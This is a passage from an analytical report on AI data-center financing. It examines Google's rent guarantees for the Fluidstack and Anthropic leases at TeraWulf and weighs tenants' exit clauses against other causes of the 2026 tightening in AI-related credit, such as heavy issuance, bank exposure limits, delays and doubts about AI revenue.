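Google must take over the lease, rather than pay the fee, if Fluidstack defaults within the first six years and the equipment installed in the building can draw at least half of the agreed power. This gives lenders a paying tenant in a building that is already in use. If Fluidstack defaults before it has installed much equipment, Google can pay the fee instead, which may not cover the debt.

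If Google takes over the lease, it may not be bound for the full ten years, because the agreement also gives it a right to terminate early as tenant. TeraWulf omitted the terms of that right and the schedule of termination fees from its public filing. A bondholder would want to see both, because a fee that falls faster than the debt could leave some of the debt uncovered.

Google can also delay its choice. While Fluidstack is behind on payments but not insolvent, Google may pay the rent itself and wait to see whether Fluidstack recovers. The landlord must then try to collect the arrears from Fluidstack on Google's behalf.

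Some failures fall outside the guarantee. If Fluidstack breaches the lease in another way and the landlord decides to end it, Google can take over but doesn't have to. The guarantee can also end if the project company transfers the lease to an operator that doesn't meet the lease's standards and the lease terminates as a result, so lenders that seize the project have to choose its buyer carefully.

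Google has agreed to sign a contract with lenders that sends the termination fee straight to a designated account, so the developer's owners can't take it first. But the money could take up to 90 days to arrive after the default notice: 30 days to check the claim, up to 45 for the landlord to send an invoice, and 15 for Google to pay. Interest on $3.2 billion of bonds at their 7.75 percent coupon comes to about $62 million over that time, so the deal still needs a reserve in addition to the backstop.

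Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the bonds, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Google Backstop' Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Moody's and Fitch still rated the bonds Ba2 and BB, near the top of the junk range. Google's credit clearly attracted buyers, but they also took the risk that TeraWulf wouldn't finish the buildings.

### Google's support for Anthropic's leases

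Google made a similar promise in November 2026 for Anthropic's 20-year leases in Kentucky, which should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, for the first six years of coverage, Google can't walk away from a lease while its own AI chips, called TPUs, can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment in that building. The Kentucky test counts TPUs, whereas the Fluidstack agreements count any installed equipment, so Google's commitment in Kentucky is firmest in the buildings it could most easily use itself.

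Faisal reports that Google will support the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. Volta's lenders would want a rating trigger that adds protection, but this one removes it. Once Anthropic was doing well enough to earn that rating, bondholders would rely on its credit instead of Google's. If a rating agency downgraded Anthropic later in the 20-year lease, they would need the backstop again. An agreement that restored Google's guarantee after a downgrade would protect them much better.

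TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said Google's support had improved the project's financing terms, according to 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026). Fleury had an incentive to say so before a bond sale, and TeraWulf had not yet disclosed an interest rate. Its shares fell on the day of the announcement. Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, attributes investors' nervousness to uncertainty over who pays before the first tenant starts operating. The fall is weak evidence about the backstop, because shares of two rivals, Cipher Digital and IREN, fell much further.

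Anthropic's $35 billion chip financing gives a rough price for a guarantee. Investors accepted a 5.75 percent yield on debt Broadcom supported. They received 8.5 percent and a small discount on $4.5 billion of junior debt without that support, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise because part of it compensates junior lenders for being repaid last.

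### Where the risk goes

If Fluidstack stopped paying and Google paid a fee large enough to clear the debt, the lenders would lose nothing, but TeraWulf and Google would share the loss from the empty building.

Google would receive a stake in the project company equal to the fee it paid divided by the cost of building the project. TeraWulf expected the first 200 megawatts to cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or $1.6 billion to $2 billion in total, which is close to the $1.8 billion that Google first guaranteed. If Google had to pay most of that guarantee, it could end up owning nearly the whole project company, and TeraWulf's shareholders would lose most of their interest in it. They would also already have compensated Google for the guarantee with warrants that cover about 14 percent of TeraWulf after the expansion.

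Google could instead keep the capacity by taking over Fluidstack's lease. It would have to offer Fluidstack's largest customers up to 12 months of access on commercially reasonable terms, but it could then use the space itself or rent it out. While power is scarce, the capacity could be worth more than the rent Google had guaranteed, but in a slump Google would have a building it didn't need.

*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of rent on data centers it didn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Dina describes the guarantees as a way to sell TPUs. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose money on its Anthropic shares and its chip sales while also having to pay landlords. Google is far better able to absorb such losses than TeraWulf,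 but a lender with several Google-backed loans is less diversified than its list of tenants suggests.

Other protections also shift risk to the tenant or the developer. A termination fee sized to the debt makes the tenant responsible for the developer's borrowing if the tenant cancels. The tenant may ask for lower rent in exchange, which would reduce the cover ratio. A completion guarantee exposes the developer's other projects to losses if one project fails, although non-recourse debt was meant to keep the projects' risks separate.

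### Who can refuse

The largest hyperscalers are best able to refuse lenders' demands, because they can pay for data centers with their own cash or corporate bonds. Meta declined to commit to a long lease at Hyperion and chose to offer a residual value guarantee instead, which was still a valuable concession. Lenders then competed to finance the campus. The guarantee fueled the bidding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

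A strong tenant doesn't give its developer the same bargaining power. CleanSpark is also building for Meta, yet it had to accept a discount and staged repayment. Meta owes nothing until the building is finished, so CleanSpark's bondholders still have to worry about whether CleanSpark can finish it. A developer with cash, a record of finishing on time and a site that several tenants want could probably resist some of these terms.

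Volta and Fluidstack are less able to refuse lenders' demands. Each depends on a stronger company's credit or on a few AI customers, and a lender that dislikes their terms can finance a hyperscaler's lease instead. Anthropic has more choice than either because suppliers want its business, but TeraWulf still sought Google's support before borrowing against Anthropic's rent.

Competition among lenders can weaken all these protections. *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* (Asthana, December 2026) says that competition to finance digital infrastructure is testing them. A bank that insists on a larger reserve or a stricter consent right may lose a good borrower to a fund that doesn't, while a borrower with only one offer has to accept that lender's terms.

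## How much of the 2026 credit tightening the clauses explain

Lenders gained bargaining power in the second half of 2026, when data-center borrowers had to offer better terms to sell their loans and bonds. Some lenders named customers' exit rights as a reason. But heavy borrowing, higher interest rates, permit fights and doubts about AI revenue in the same months could each have made a loan more expensive, even if its lease had no exit clause.

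### Who blamed the contracts

The clearest link between the clauses and the tightening is in 金融界's October article, whose interviewees gave cancellation and exit rights as a key reason for lenders' caution. The article appears to relay an October 28 Bloomberg report, but the headline of that report was about a different problem, that Wall Street's AI debt machine was "starting to choke on supply". *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) cites the Bloomberg report for a complaint unrelated to contracts, from the head of technology, media and telecom lending at a large European bank, who said the bank was close to the limit of what it could lend to the sector.

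Coverage from earlier in October put less weight on contracts. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, lists mid-October articles on the strain in AI debt from the Financial Times, The New York Times and Axios. According to Parekh, the Financial Times blamed project delays, public backlash and shaky investor confidence. In the Axios article, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, Mills (2026) blamed the gap between AI spending and AI revenue, along with banks' fear of lending too much to one industry. Mills doesn't mention cancellation rights.

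Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) came closer to 金融界's account on November 9. Two sources said lenders were examining deadlines, service obligations and "the conditions under which large technology customers could reduce or terminate commitments". The lenders were also testing whether projects could keep paying their debts in a recession.

These statements are good evidence that lenders care about exit rights, but weaker evidence that exit rights caused the tightening, because a lender that is nervous for any reason will read the contract more carefully. Lenders also have a reason to complain publicly about contract terms, since doing so may win them better ones.

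### What happened to prices, and when

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The cost of insuring Oracle's debt reaches its highest level since the 2008 financial crisis |
| June 2026 | Borrowers issue $113 billion of AI-related debt worldwide |
| July | S&P cuts Oracle's rating to one step above junk |
| From July | Developers sell four high-yield data-center bonds, all at a discount |
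| September | Monthly AI debt issuance falls to $23 billion |
| September 18 | News emerges that banks are offering the Project Jupiter loan at about 90 cents on the dollar |
| September 24 | Oracle's force majeure notice becomes public |
| Mid-October | CoreWeave's bond yields pass 15 percent |
| November 9 | Reuters reports that some lenders are reluctant to finance even guaranteed deals |

Much of the tightening came before Oracle's notice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Wall Street had become less eager to lend for AI. According to Morgan Stanley figures in 华尔街见闻, only three of the ten high-yield data-center bonds sold in the 12 months before July included a discount, while all four sold since then did. If the seven discounts were spread at random across the 14 sales, there would be about a 3.5 percent chance that the last four all had one. The change is probably real, although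 14 sales is a small sample.

At least two of the four discounted sales took place before the notice. In mid-August, the developer Zenith Arc sold bonds at 99.5 cents on the dollar to build a data center for the trading firm Jane Street. The bonds' yield then rose above that of older bonds with the same rating. CleanSpark's discounted sale followed in early September. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife, said investors had accepted deal structures much more readily at the start of the year.

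The cost of default insurance also rose long before the notice. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, which charge a regular fee and pay out if a named company defaults. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI’s Borrowing Binge* (2025) reported that Oracle's swaps were already expensive in December 2025, when banks were looking for ways to pass on their AI risk. Morgan Stanley, for example, had considered a "significant risk transfer", a form of insurance against losses on its loans. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reported that the cost of insuring US technology debt had reached a record by mid-October 2026. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) names CoreWeave and Oracle among the companies whose default investors were insuring against.

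CoreWeave's yields passed 15 percent during a selloff lasting several days. Its shares fell 15.5 percent, then recovered after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company. Mills reports no change in CoreWeave's customer contracts that could explain either move. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports that investors were arguing over how much the price moves meant.

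The exit clauses alone can't explain why prices changed between June and October 2026, because a lease signed in 2025 gave the tenant the same rights in both months. Lenders must have come to believe that tenants were more likely to use the clauses or that an exit would cost more, or else had other worries.

### More debt than investors wanted

Heavy borrowing fits the timing of the tightening better than the clauses do. By early October 2026, companies had sold about $55 billion of AI-related high-yield bonds that year, and hyperscalers had sold nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists said AI borrowers' bond sales were straining portfolios because they would continue for years and came with little warning. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from about $250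 billion in fiscal 2026. Investors who expect that much new debt have good reason to wait for a better price.

Tenants' exit rights don't fully explain why AI debt became more expensive in 2026, because borrowing costs also rose on hyperscalers' own bonds, which don't depend on one lease that a tenant can cancel. Investors measure the risk of these bonds by the spread, the extra yield over a safe benchmark such as US government bonds. By early October, 华尔街见闻 reported, hyperscalers' spreads had risen by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.04 points across the investment-grade market. By November 9, Bank of America put the rise on ten-year hyperscaler bonds at about 0.5 points, against roughly 0.2 for strong industrial companies with no tie to AI.

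New debt issuance fell by 80 percent from June to September while investors were demanding higher yields, which suggests that lenders had become less willing to lend. If borrowers had wanted to borrow more and lenders had been as willing as before, both borrowing and yields would have risen. The supply of debt could still explain the tightening if investors had bought so much by the summer that they had little room for more. Monthly totals also vary widely, because a few very large deals can make up most of a month's borrowing.

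Higher yields on US government bonds added to developers' costs. One banker said investors who once accepted a long construction period and an inexperienced developer in exchange for a high yield were moving to safer debt that now offered a similar return. If a project needs a 12 percent return and its debt costs nearly that much, the owners have little reason to build it.

Higher Treasury yields raise costs for nearly all borrowers, so they can't explain why investors singled out AI companies. Credit spreads, which measure yields relative to Treasuries, also exclude most of that effect. Two days before the Oracle news, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors were cautious about highly rated AI bonds while bidding eagerly for bank and industrial bonds. Treasury yields and AI borrowing are also connected. Federal Reserve chair Warsh said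 in September that large technology bond sales were crowding out other borrowers and were one reason Treasury yields had risen.

### Banks that had lent enough

A bank that has reached its limit on lending to one industry or company may refuse a loan even if it finds the lease acceptable. The best example is the $38 billion Texas and Wisconsin package, which JPMorgan and MUFG struggled to sell on because other banks were near their internal limits.

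The three banks that 华尔街见闻 describes as more cautious had all taken leading roles in Oracle-linked deals. MUFG led the $38 billion package with JPMorgan, Sumitomo Mitsui helped lead the $18 billion Jupiter loan, and Société Générale led a $7.1 billion financing for the first Stargate site. The deals total about $63 billion of debt linked to one company, a concentration that even a perfect lease for the next Oracle campus wouldn't have reduced.

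Other banks were also lending a growing share of their money to data centers. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centers reached $29 billion at the end of September, or 12 percent of its commercial real estate lending, up from 8 percent three years earlier. The category also includes other property, so these figures overstate the bank's data-center loans within that business. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed the bank was tightening credit. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' "books have become full".

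Some lenders had even become reluctant to finance deals backed by Google or Anthropic. This fits banks' limits on exposure to a single company, since another guarantee from Google adds to what a bank already has at stake with it. Fear that a tenant will stop paying is a weak explanation, because Google could easily cover the rent. But exit rights could still matter before a building opens, when a guarantee like Google's at Lake Mariner has not yet taken effect.

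Banks continued to reduce their exposure in November. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they were selling debt tied to data centers and chips while public opposition threatened large projects.

### Late buildings and local opposition

Construction delays are the hardest rival explanation to separate from the clauses, because a late building may give the tenant a right to leave. CleanSpark's bondholders, for example, demanded concessions even though the tenant is Meta, which 华尔街见闻 attributes to construction risk. Investors who fear a delay may fear both its direct cost and the loss of the tenant, and the two effects can't be separated in the bond's price.

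In October 2026, AI tenants were also demanding penalties of more than $5 million a day for late delivery, up from about $1 million earlier in the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Penalty Clauses Surged to $5M a Day* (2026), which relays reporting from The Information. Developers may have negotiated lower penalties.

The hypothetical $8 billion project used earlier to estimate creditors' losses has net rent of about $3.1 million a day, so a delay penalty of $5 million a day would exceed the rent the project company was losing. If the company had to pay the penalty in cash, its $439 million reserve would last 88 days, compared with more than 14 months at $1 million a day. This is the strongest evidence that contract terms could have contributed to a change in lenders' behavior within the year, but it concerns delay penalties rather than the right to cancel.

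Local opposition made delays more likely. In the November elections, voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). It also cites an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that pauses or costly conditions could affect 37.5 gigawatts of the US capacity planned for 2028. That is about 18 times Hyperion's capacity. Analysts at the investment bank Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that delays or moratoriums could hurt.

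The elections can't explain discounts that began in July, but they probably contributed to the further pullback in November. Reuters' sources said some lenders had changed their minds within the previous few days. During those days, the Nasdaq 100, a share index dominated by technology companies, also lost $2.5 trillion in value in one day. The elections and the fall in shares came too close together for anyone to say with confidence how much each mattered.

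### Doubts about AI revenue

Some investors doubted that AI would earn enough to repay what companies were spending on it. Fu and Gaw (2026) reported in *Debt markets preach caution on AI as bubble worries grow* that questions about AI's profitability were raising data centers' borrowing costs by August. The research firm Gartner predicted in October that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue by then. It also expected more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating as independent companies by 2030.

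OpenAI's fundraising gave lenders a more immediate reason to worry. The company had reportedly secured about $11 billion of a planned $30 billion funding round, and then cut the target to $20 billion. A shortage of money at OpenAI would also weaken Oracle, which is counting on OpenAI's payments.

Oracle's bonds reacted far more than those of other hyperscalers. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the results of a Reuters analysis of 110 AI-related bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033. The analysis covers the three months to early December.

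| Borrower | Median rise in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |

The table shows that spreads on Oracle's bonds rose by more than those on the landlords' debt, which is hard to explain if tenants' exit rights were the main cause of the tightening. If Oracle could leave its leases cheaply, it could cut its costs when money ran short, so its bondholders would be safer and its spreads should have risen by less. Reuters blames the rise on Oracle's debt burden, which is far higher than the cash the company generates. Oracle's firm commitments to landlords, including its lease at Jupiter, probably made investors more worried about its bonds.

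Anthropic's results are some evidence against the doubts about revenue. Its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, and it began to generate more cash than it spent. But doubts about revenue and fear of exit rights can reinforce each other. A tenant that can't sell its computing has more reason to leave its contract, so the same clause looks riskier to lenders when they expect less demand.

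### What had changed by December

Higher borrowing costs had not closed the market at the start of October. 华尔街见闻 reported that no major deal had been withdrawn and that weak pricing had not stopped any active syndication. Minnaar described the change as one of concessions, with developers racing to open data centers and treating borrowing costs as secondary.

Some companies had changed their fundraising plans by early November. Nebius considered selling a high-yield bond in September but dropped the idea in October, Reuters reported. It then took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. The AI cloud company Firmus shelved a planned share sale that would have valued the company at more than $30 billion. Neither case contradicts the early October report, because Nebius had not begun selling its bond and Firmus was selling shares. But they suggest that the pressure was affecting more than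 price, and that weaker companies could no longer assume investors would buy whatever they offered.

Large companies could still borrow. By November 2, SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft had raised $25 billion, together almost three times all the AI debt issued in September. Analysts at Bank of America said in late October that money remained ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with a supplier's guarantee. That view looked weaker for guaranteed projects within two weeks, when Reuters reported that lenders were reluctant to finance them. But selling such debt remained possible. In early December, TeraWulf was preparing its $5 billion bond sale with Google's support.

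Meta also kept access to funding, and few borrowers had stronger credit. It still worried about competition for investors' money, a problem that no change to a lease can solve. When it announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, it explained that it would be prudent to do so "before even more companies have absorbed available capital".

### How much is left for the clauses

Spreads on data-center projects' bonds rose 1.03 percentage points more than spreads on the four strongest hyperscalers' bonds. That difference is a generous upper limit on what exit rights could explain, because it also includes the effects of construction delays, local opposition, difficult refinancing and weaker tenants. Riskier bonds also usually fall further in price than safe ones in any selloff.

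The expected-loss formula gives a sense of what lenders would have to believe for exit rights to explain the whole difference. In the invented project, an exit without a fee cost lenders 15 percent of their money if the next tenant paid 60 percent of the old rent:

added yearly chance of exit = 1.03 percent ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.9 percent

Over five years, that adds up to about a 30 percent chance that a tenant leaves. If the loss were 41 percent, as it was when the new tenant paid 40 percent of the old rent, the added chance would be 2.5 percent a year, or about 12 percent over five years. Lenders usually want to be paid more than their expected loss, so smaller chances might be enough to explain the tightening. Even so, an increase of this size in three months seems large when no lender is known to have lost money because a tenant cancelled a signed lease.

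Project Jupiter is a more direct test. Oracle must pay with or without power. *$ORCL's New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms* (Mark, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the lease terms as "hell-or-high-water." Yet the firm lease didn't protect the loan's price, as banks were offering the loan at a discount before the notice became public. Buyers may not have known all the lease terms, but even a lender that did would have had to worry about Oracle's credit and the refinancing.

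Peck reported a short-lived jump in Oracle-linked project spreads after the notice, which suggests that investors put some price on the risk of cancellation.

The Beacon Point and River Bend bonds offer the closest comparison between leases. Their yields differ by 0.2 points, which suggests a modest effect even if the leases account for the whole gap. Nervous lenders might charge more for a weak lease now, but the exit clauses still more plausibly explain a few tenths of a point than the full 1.03 points.

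An average understates the effect of the clauses on the projects where they matter most. The hedge fund refused to invest because the other party could leave after a three-month delay. Since it didn't just ask for a few tenths of a point more, its decision doesn't appear in any bond price. Exit rights probably explain more of the difficulty of borrowing for unfinished buildings with one tenant that can leave without penalty if delivery is late, and very little of it for finished buildings with a firm lease.
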